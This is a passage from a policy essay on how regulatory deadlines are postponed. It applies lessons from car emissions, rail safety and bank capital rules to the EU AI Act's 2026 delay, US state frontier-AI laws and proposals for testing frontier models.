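A reader can answer these questions on the day a government announces a postponement:

- Will the full requirement return on a stated date without a new decision, and who has the power to move that date again?
- Has the government also reopened the content of the rule, or said that it will?
- What must a firm do, and by when, to keep the extra time?
- What must firms do in the meantime that they were not already doing?
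- Does anyone who would gain from the rule, such as a supplier or a better-prepared rival, agree that the original date was impossible?

The 2015 train control extension does well on all but the last two questions, because Congress set no interim standard and the warnings came mainly from the railways. The chemical accident delay does badly on nearly all of them. California's 1996 decision shows how the questions can mislead. The 10 per cent quota was due to return automatically in 2003, the Board had not reopened it, and independent specialists agreed that the batteries would not be ready. The decision does badly only on the third and fourth questions, because the companies had promised a few thousand cars and got the same relief whatever else they did.

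Other signs appear only later, including whether firms spent the time on compliance, whether costs fell, whether a second postponement followed, and whether companies had hidden what they could do. The prosecutors' detailed evidence that carmakers had jointly held back became public only in 1971, two years after the government sued them.

### Other explanations

An affordable way to comply probably matters as well as the design of the delay, but falling costs do not explain all the results. Catalysts saved enough fuel to cover their cost, and refrigerator makers found affordable substitutes for CFCs, while electric cars stayed expensive until long after California had given up its quotas. Train control never became cheap compared with its official safety benefits, but the railways still finished it. Bank capital needs no new technology, so falling costs cannot explain why banks met the 2010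 ratios early while the 2017 package has stalled in the United States.

Political support is a more serious rival explanation, because a legislature that strongly wants a rule will write good conditions and defend the rule later. The capital ratios came soon after a financial crisis, and the American retreat came when memories of it had faded and a new government wanted looser rules. But a rule can also create political support. Choices' *Policy Durability Taxes versus Standards* describes how California's air rules increased the number of people who benefited from clean technology and so had a reason to defend the policy.

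Comparisons within one law hold politics roughly constant. In 1977 the same act of Congress kept the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for cars but loosened the nitrogen oxides limit. The important differences were that carmakers were close to meeting the first two limits, and that scientists disagreed about whether health required the third to be so strict. The act also gave states until the end of 1982, and in some cases 1987, to meet air quality standards originally due in 1975 and 1976. Many areas missed those dates too, and the law now puts them on what Legal Planet describes as something like probation. Regulators can test cars before companies sell them, but they cannot stop a city from having dirty air. The missed dates did not mean failure, since average carbon monoxide levels had fallen by 86 per cent by 2015, according to Carlson and Burtraw.

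The choice of cases is another problem, because quiet failures leave few records. Of the 32 initiatives that McCray and colleagues examined, six were promises of regular review that they could not confirm anyone had kept. Studying less famous cases helps a little. Ashford and colleagues compared ten regulations on chemicals and workplace hazards, most of them little known today, and found that industries usually complied with strict limits they had called doubtful or impossible. But they were looking for innovation, so their selection may have favoured rules that produced it.

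### What the cases can support

Two conditions look necessary for a productive delay. The requirement must take effect after the delay without a new decision, and at least one firm must be close to meeting it. Both conditions held in all four productive cases and for methyl bromide. In those five cases the final requirement was also set by statute, treaty or national law, so no single agency could change it, although the British bank rules could soon be a counterexample to the need for this. Interim standards, tests for extra time and outside judges look helpful but not necessary, since for each of them at least one productive delay succeeded without it. Milestones fall between necessary and helpful, because methyl bromide reached its full ban without any.

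Four productive cases are weak evidence. Suppose that eight conditions had no effect and were each present in half of all delays. A given condition would still have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in all four productive cases, and the chance that at least one of the eight would do so is about 40 per cent. Only three of the four are strictly delays, because the capital ratios were never postponed. The table's rows are not independent either, because five concern bank rules from one committee and eight are American. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each rule turned out, which makes it easy to remember a successful rule's milestones as firm and a failed rule's as weak.

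The outcomes also depend on when one judges them. In 1976, the hydrocarbon limit would have looked eroded. By the mid-1990s, the looser nitrogen oxides limit might have seemed excusable, because the original figure had begun to apply. In 2022, California seemed to have recovered its electric car quotas.

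## The European Union's postponement of AI Act duties

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and postponed the most demanding part in July 2026. Nobody can yet say how this delay will end, so judging it now is like judging California's battery decision in 1996.

The Act regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's summary, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a bank refuse a loan, and AI safety components in products, as in robot-assisted surgery. A company that develops such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, let people oversee it and make it reliable.

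These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them by 16 months. Systems built into regulated products, which already had until 2027, got another year. The regulation is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, an omnibus being a law that amends many provisions at once.

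| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine the developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
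| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects after 2027 because the Act largely exempts older systems. A system on the market before the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The preamble to the 2026 law adds that if one unit is sold in time, the exemption covers all later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 and go on selling it for years without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The 2024 Act already contained the exemption, but the delay extends it to another 16 months of products. Software changes often, so many of these products may lose the exemption quickly,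 depending on how strictly regulators interpret "significant".

### General-purpose models

Lawmakers did not change the duties on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Since August 2025 their developers have had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

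The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine within the first four months would have been unusually quick, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

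The 2026 law also widened the Office's powers. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises, copy records, order access to a system and impose daily penalties on a company that doesn't comply. The Commission's proposal estimated that the extra work would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other posts.

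### Late standards and missing authorities

The best argument for the delay is that the EU did not have the harmonised standards ready. These are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, and a company that follows one counts as complying with the matching part of the Act. Without one, a company has to decide for itself what adequate accuracy or human oversight means and defend its answer to a regulator.

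The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records the delays to the standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

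National enforcement was late too. Member states had to appoint their authorities by August 2025, but few had done so by February 2026, according to *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Several authorities expected to lack full capacity before 2027. If nobody enforces a duty, companies that obey it bear costs that their competitors avoid.

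Denmark's digital minister argued for delay in an October 2025 interview, reported in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. He said companies did not have the right standards, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" People with less at stake also supported the change. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, notes that the EU's Economic and Social Committee backed tying the deadlines to the standards. The briefing also cites an academic at a Brussels think tank who thought the longer timeline reasonable.

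The minister overstated the problem, because standards are voluntary and a company can comply without them, though at greater cost and with less certainty. The general-purpose duties took effect on time even though the standards for them were further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write any. It instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption that they comply. High-risk duties are harder to introduce this way because they apply to small software firms, hospitals and schools, whereas only a few large companies train leading models. Still, the comparison suggests that the EU could have applied some of the high-risk duties with guidance alone.

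### A date tied to readiness, or a fixed one

The European Commission first wanted the duties to start after it decided that companies had enough support to comply. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued on 19 November 2025, gave stand-alone systems six months to comply after that decision and systems in products 12 months. Even without a decision, the duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

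The Parliament and the Council dropped the Commission decision from the proposal and made the long-stop dates the only dates. This can only have delayed the duties, because a decision could bring them forward but never push them back. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* criticised the proposal for letting the Commission keep moving the deadlines, but the Commission could have moved them only up to the long-stop dates. Its decision would have mattered only if it had declared companies ready before June 2027 for stand-alone systems, or before August 2027 for products. The standards are arriving so slowly that lawmakers probably gave up little by dropping it.

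The two designs create different incentives for the people who write the standards, many of whom work for companies that the duties will bind. Under the Commission's plan, finishing a standard would have brought the deadline closer, so a company that wanted more time had a reason to draw out the drafting. This is the ratchet effect from Yao's model of carmakers. The Commission could have limited this by counting its own guidelines or technical specifications as sufficient support. With a fixed date, a company gains no time by drafting slowly, because the duty applies even if the standard is unfinished.

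The new deadline will only work if companies believe it. The preamble to the 2026 law gives late standards as a main reason for the postponement, so everyone involved has just seen late standards lead to more time. In Kleit's terms, the chance of relief at the next deadline has gone up.

Companies plan more easily around a fixed date. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called six months' notice too short and the mechanism "arbitrary", and asked for the two fixed dates that became law. CCIA Europe represents large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Telecoms associations instead asked for the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place, and an association of small firms also wanted the dates tied to standards. Governments preferred fixed dates. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected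 in February, Denmark supported "definitive deadlines", and the Council adopted them as its position on 13 March. Two Parliament committees backed them five days later by 101 votes to 9.

CCIA Europe had changed its position. Agence Europe's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* reports that the group had earlier asked the EU to halt the Act until everything missing was in place. An open-ended pause suited companies that wanted time, and so did removing a mechanism that could only shorten the pause. The banks' position on timing shifted similarly once the American capital rules became softer. CCIA Europe also had an ordinary reason for the change, since its members have to schedule engineering work.

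The fixed dates may still be too early for the industry. DIGITALEUROPE says that companies typically need at least 12 months to adopt a standard after the EU has formally recognised it. To leave that much time before December 2027, the standards for stand-alone systems had to be ready by 2 December 2026, but only one had been published by late October.

### The campaign to stop the clock

Industry began asking for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 about 50 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Carrefour, wrote to the Commission, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. They wanted a two-year pause, both to prepare and to allow "further simplification of the new rules", according to the letter quoted in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. Out-Law News reports that they wanted the pause to cover general-purpose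 models too.

The Commission at first rejected calls to pause the AI Act. In September one of its directors told a Parliament committee that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Two months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. It had already left open the possibility of a pause, so the proposal was less of a retreat than it looks. In the summer Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause if the standards and guidelines weren't ready. By then the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their second deadline.

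On 9 July 2025, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. The table compares various groups' requests with the law.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause, including general-purpose models | About 50 large companies | 16 and 12 months, for high-risk systems only |
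| Fixed dates instead of a readiness decision | CCIA Europe, Denmark | Granted |
| Start a year after standards are in place | Telecoms associations | Refused |
| Pass the delay separately and debate the content later | DIGITALEUROPE | Refused |
| Move all regulated products out of the Act and into their own safety laws | DIGITALEUROPE | Machinery only |
| 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content | DIGITALEUROPE, CCIA Europe | Four months, for older systems only |
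| Keep the public register of systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Civil society groups | Kept, with a shorter form |
| No delay and no reopening | 43 associations | Refused |

No group got everything it wanted, though the associations that opposed any change got the least. The order of events is better evidence of influence than a count of refused requests, which can mislead here as it could for the Basel rules. The Commission's proposal would not have moved machinery out of the Act. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations sent lawmakers a joint statement arguing that each sector's own safety law should deal with AI in its products. The committees' text of 18 March lightened the burden on such products, and the final law moved machinery out of the Act. On Carpenter and Moss's test, this sequence is a stronger sign of influence than the delay, which the state of the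 standards and the wishes of several governments can explain. It doesn't prove capture, since machines already had to pass safety checks and two overlapping sets of rules might add cost without adding safety.

### The case against

The delay mainly harms the people whom high-risk systems assess. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program in 2027 can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the Commission's own summary calls existing legislation "insufficient" for the problems AI may bring. Much of this harm will go unrecorded, because applicants rarely learn why a program turned them down.

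The Commission did not try to estimate how much protection would be lost through the delay. It did no impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. But according to Niestadt, it estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. As in the chemical accident case, a government that counts the savings should also count the lost protection.

Opponents also objected that the EU had changed the rules along with the dates. The consumer organisation BEUC said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes, and two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Lawmakers scaled back some of the Commission's proposals, but the 2026 regulation still loosened several provisions.

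- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently. They must take steps to support that understanding. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies altogether.
- AI that only improves convenience, performance or non-safety quality checks no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.
- The Commission can limit the Act's requirements for other regulated products if their own safety laws give at least equal protection.
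- Machinery leaves the main part of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law.

For stand-alone systems, however, the core requirements on risk, data, records and human oversight barely changed. Lawmakers also tightened the Act with the new ban on sexual images.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo criticises the omnibus for making mostly cosmetic changes, so that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". DIGITALEUROPE made a similar complaint before the vote in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), warning that haste could lock flaws into the law for years.

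The complaint is partly right, because a postponement can't fix a badly designed requirement, even if it can fix late standards and missing authorities. If Raposo is right about the requirements, companies will be no readier in December 2027 and the EU will face the same choice again. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether the requirements are badly designed, because hardly anyone has had to apply them. Delay is also reasonable when the missing standards and authorities are on their way, but the record of CEN and CENELEC is the best reason to doubt that they are.

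### Applying the five questions

For stand-alone systems, the full requirement returns automatically on a date that only the Parliament and the Council can change, acting on a Commission proposal. That is better protection than the chemical accident rule had, but lawmakers have just shown that they can change the date in eight months. The requirements for machinery are less secure because they depend on the Commission writing new rules that apply by August 2028. Other products may face lighter requirements, since the Commission has until August 2027 to decide which requirements their own safety laws already cover.

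Lawmakers reopened the Act's content along with its timing, and more changes may follow. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the main part of the Act. The 2026 law left them in, but the proposal shows there is pressure to narrow that part. The Commission is also reviewing the EU's digital laws as a whole.

Companies get the extra time unconditionally. A provider that spent 2025 preparing gets the same 16 months as one that did nothing, and the exemption for older systems rewards a company that launches a product before the deadline without preparing it to comply. The EU could have attached a condition to the delay, as Congress did for the railways, by requiring providers to register their high-risk systems or file a compliance plan.

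No interim standard applies to high-risk systems during the delay. Companies must respect the bans, and since August 2026 they have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, but providers of high-risk systems can postpone most of their work. The law does set deadlines for the authorities, which makes sense because they were late. The Commission must publish guidance on overlapping product rules by 1 August 2027 and on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, and each country must have a supervised testing scheme running by 2 August 2027. However, the monitoring guidance may arrive only three months before companies need it, and the law sets no date for the standards, whose absence was the main reason for the delay.

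The evidence is mixed on the last question, whether anyone who would gain from the rule agrees that the original date was impossible, and none of it matches the catalyst suppliers' testimony of 1973. Outsiders can check that the standards were late, and the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing the Act's practical problems. But BEUC, which represents consumers, objected to the delay, and small businesses told the Commission that they wanted guidance and simpler compliance more than changes to the law.

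By these answers, the delay is more like the delays that eroded than those that worked. It does well only on the question of the date, and only for stand-alone systems. It resembles California's 1996 decision but is weaker in one respect, because lawmakers immediately reopened the content of the rules. But the legislature set this date itself, so it is harder to move than California's was.

Some of the evidence will come only in 2027. By September it should be clear whether the Commission has met its deadlines and whether the EU has recognised enough standards for companies to use. Providers could also show that the requirements are workable by complying early, and the first to do so would probably defend the date, as the refrigeration manufacturers did.

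The omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, so at that pace a second postponement would have to be proposed by late March 2027 to become law before the December deadline. But the EU can move much faster when it changes only a date. In 2025 it postponed its rules on company sustainability reports in about seven weeks. Companies may therefore not know until the autumn of 2027 whether the December deadline will hold.

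## Scheduling the duties of frontier AI developers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The binding duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, come from the states. California's duties took effect on the date its legislature chose. New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, in a weaker form than its legislature first passed. Colorado regulated a wider group of companies and replaced its law before its requirements took effect.

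| State law | What happened to the date | What happened to the content |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Kept: 1 January 2026, with some provisions a year later | No change |
| New York, RAISE Act | Moved to 1 January 2027 | Maximum fines fell by nine-tenths |
| Colorado, AI Act | Moved from 1 February 2026 to 30 June, then to 1 January 2027 | No change at first, then a narrower law |

### Three state timetables

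California settled what its frontier AI law would require before it set a date. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, and on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls its "pared-back successor". Early proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. Companies can write such documents quickly, which probably helps to explain why California did not postpone the date.

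New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, requires developers to publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it delays enforcement until January 2027 and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final version also defines large developers by annual revenue above $500 million instead of by computing power, so a first fine is less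 than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

This is erosion by the definition used here, but it may not be permanent. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without a new vote.

Colorado's 2024 law covered companies that build or use AI to help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It applied to far more than frontier developers, but it is the clearest American example of an AI law that was postponed and then replaced. In August 2025, after lawmakers failed to agree on changes in a special session, Governor Jared Polis signed a five-month postponement. Lawyers quoted by CFO Dive noted at the time that the delay gave the legislature "another chance to amend the law". In May 2026, less than seven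 weeks before the new deadline, Polis signed a replacement.

Colorado's new law will require companies to disclose their use of automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, correct wrong data and offer human review, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. It does not impose a duty of care or require risk management programmes or impact assessments.

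Colorado did face industry pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, as did the US Justice Department, and the legislature rewrote it before any court had ruled. But Governor Polis also had his own objections to such laws. He had publicly supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for strict rules.

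### Federal attempts to override the states

A developer deciding how much to spend preparing for New York's date also has to guess what Washington will do. In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute, so the state laws still stand.

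Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to trade state rules for federal ones. Their June 2026 draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The three-year limit was a sunset clause on this relief, but that is a long time in an industry that replaces its leading models within months.

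The pair's FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas include the main subjects of the New York law. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill to set minimum standards, so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

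### Delaying a rule and delaying a technology

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for something different from a delay in regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. A second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law to bring this about. Its five principles appear in more detail in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

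- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began to train one or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block releases and internal training through a defined process.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
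- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the wait Amodei wants in law would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

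Postponing a rule that slows a technology lets the technology advance faster. When the EPA gave carmakers another year in 1973, they went on selling cars that polluted more than the full limits allowed. By contrast, when a developer postpones a model, the public goes without the model's benefits but does not face its risks.

If outside tests are too immature to be compulsory in 2027, people could argue from this either that lawmakers should excuse developers from testing until the tests improve, or that developers should hold back the models that most need testing. The economic argument for waiting more strongly supports holding models back, provided that somebody uses the time to learn and the possible harm is irreversible.

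*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, answered in September that companies can slow down without the government's permission. They can, and Anthropic has, but a company that slows alone loses ground to its rivals, and Amodei says a single defector would be enough to endanger the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown needs several leading labs in several countries to agree. An agreement among rivals to hold back a product also looks uncomfortably like the carmakers' pact of the 1960s, though its purpose would be the opposite, and this is another reason to put the slowdown in a statute.

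### Capture alleged from both sides

Sacks called Amodei's November outline "regulatory capture". He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of testing and evaluators, while the many small companies that build custom models cannot. Peltzman made the same point about drug approval, and the economics is sound. But the argument is weaker against this outline, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter on technology and investment. A small firm adapting a model for a hospital would pay nothing. The company most at risk is one about to reach the frontier, which would face the whole cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

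Six weeks earlier Anthropic had faced the reverse accusation. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

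Neither accusation can yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress has passed nothing and federal policy has not shifted in anyone's favour. Critics say a leading developer could gain either from a strict law that keeps newcomers out or from a lax one that makes its own models hard to block and cancels stricter state rules. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its training delay. That suggests investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much, but one day's trading is weak evidence of motive.

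### What carries over from the older cases

There are about as few frontier AI developers as there were carmakers in 1970. With four or five companies, a regulator can read every plan and visit every site, as the railway regulator did with 41 companies. But a small group can also miss a deadline together, and California, the EPA and the EU all found it hard to punish an industry when that happened. Rivalry offers some protection. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and in Puller's model, when firms are that close, no single firm can keep a standard low by holding back.

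The speed of the industry changes how much harm an extension can do. A car sold under the looser limits of 1975 polluted for about a decade, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in a day. But a developer that replaces its best model every four months would release three during a one-year extension, each possibly stronger than the last, and it cannot recall any model that people have downloaded.

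The 1973 decision relied on a test everyone accepted, which measured grams of pollutant emitted per mile after 50,000 miles. Nobody has an equivalent test for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. A company could pass today's tests and still be dangerous, or fail a badly designed test despite being safe. The bank regulators' corrected trading rules are a useful precedent for postponing a duty while measurements improve.

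Judge Leventhal thought that, with cars, wrongly refusing more time was a worse mistake than wrongly granting it, but the reverse may be true with AI. For a duty to test models that might help somebody make a biological weapon, wrongly granting an extension could be catastrophic, while wrongly refusing one would cost a company some months of sales. This reasoning applies to testing for large-scale harm but is a poor guide to paperwork duties, where lateness hurts few people.

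Developers also hold most of the evidence about their own progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. That figure bears on how close recursive self-improvement is, and outsiders know it only because the company published it. The EPA could test a Ford itself, and scientists in South Korea could detect illegal CFC-11 in the air, but nobody outside a company can measure how it uses an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap, much as examiners do inside large banks.

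### Calendar dates or capability thresholds

California's law combines a calendar date with a threshold for computing power. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model trained with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tuned with another 0.4 × 10²⁶ would therefore be covered. Computing power is easy to count, and a company knows in advance how much it will use. But it is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computing power.

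A capability threshold starts a duty when a model can do something specific, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. In September Amodei suggested slowing frontier development either by limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that reach a threshold without matching safety. According to Parekh's follow-up post in *AI* (2026), Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have made a similar proposal, in which shared limits rise only as developers prove their safeguards, but Parekh notes that it includes no government role or means of enforcement.

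Who bears the consequences of being late depends on whether a duty is triggered by a calendar date or a capability threshold. If the date arrives and nobody is ready, the government has to choose between enforcing the rule and excusing everyone, and it usually excuses them. If a company reaches the threshold unprepared, it has to hold its model back until it is ready, which protects the public in the meantime and gives the company a strong reason to hurry.

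Thresholds have serious weaknesses, though. Somebody must measure the capability, and a developer may avoid running a test that would start a duty, which is a form of the ratchet effect. A model might also cross the threshold earlier than its makers expected, before testers have had time to prepare. And legislators can argue over a threshold as easily as over a date. A law could use both, starting the duty on a fixed date or when any model crosses the threshold, whichever comes first. The European Commission's first plan for high-risk systems had a similar design.

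### A worked example

Suppose Congress passes a law in mid-2027 that requires licensed outsiders, from 1 January 2028, to test every new frontier model before its developer releases it or uses it internally. There are too few trained testers, and some developers have no secure way to let them in. Congress could postpone the duty for everyone, as the EU did, or offer a conditional extension such as this one.

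| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Developers that by 1 October 2027 have filed a dated plan and let outsiders test one model already on sale |
| Interim standard | Evaluators work inside the company, and it may bring out only models about as capable as those it already sells |
| Milestones | Testers have full access by 1 April 2028, finish a complete trial by 1 July, and confirm by 1 October that the company has fixed the faults they found |
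| Technical judge | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation chooses the testers and publishes whether each step is complete |
| End date | 31 December 2028, written into the statute, with no second extension |
| Price | Each month, 0.1 per cent of the previous year's revenue, without refund |

Most of the terms come from the older cases. As with the railways, the government must grant the extension to any company that meets the tests, but here a company that misses a step loses the extension. The end date falls three weeks before the next president takes office, so a new administration could not quietly let the duty lapse, as happened with the EPA's chemical accident rule. The Center would need more staff, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year for it. Developers would pay into a common fund for the testers. Under Anthropic's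 October draft, labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

Developer A gave outside evaluators access during 2026. It meets the duty on 1 January 2028, pays no charge, and can release a much stronger model as soon as the testers finish testing it. Developer A therefore has a commercial reason to defend the end date, as the refrigeration manufacturers did. It also has a reason to lobby for tests modelled on its own procedures, so the Center should write the tests.

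Developer B has prepared very little. If it also misses the October filing, it can keep selling its existing models but cannot release a new one until outsiders have tested it. This restriction would hurt B without closing it, so a regulator could realistically impose it. Ruckelshaus had no such option with Chrysler. If B does file, it can keep updating its products while it catches up, but each month until then, A can offer customers something stronger. B therefore loses least by finishing early.

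Suppose B earns $5 billion a year, setting up access for testers costs $40 million at a normal pace and $70 million in a hurry, and B sees an even chance of Congress dropping the duty at the end of 2028. If the extension is free and unconditional, waiting costs B $35 million on average, less than the $40 million it would spend by starting now, so it waits. A charge of $5 million a month, or $60 million for the year, raises the average cost of waiting to $95 million. Waiting costs $60 million even if B is certain that Congress will drop the duty on the last day. The charge therefore gives B a reason not to wait even if it doesn't believe the deadline, which was not true in any earlier case.

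The design has gaps. The charge does not protect against a repeal before January 2028. If A and B are both late, neither gains a competitive advantage over the other, and only the charge, the end date and foreign competition give them a reason to finish. The Center would have to defend its measure of "about as capable." Because the Center is part of the Commerce Department, the president's appointees could pressure it, although publishing each finding would make that harder to hide.

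### Objections to firm deadlines

The best argument against any fixed date is that the tests are immature. A regulator rushing to meet a deadline may approve bad tests, and developers may then train their models to pass them. Carpenter's work on drug approvals suggests this danger is real. But the fixed date can apply to evaluators' access to models, while the tests change every year. Giving evaluators access, recording incidents and running trials do not require a finished science of testing, and they are how testers would improve it.

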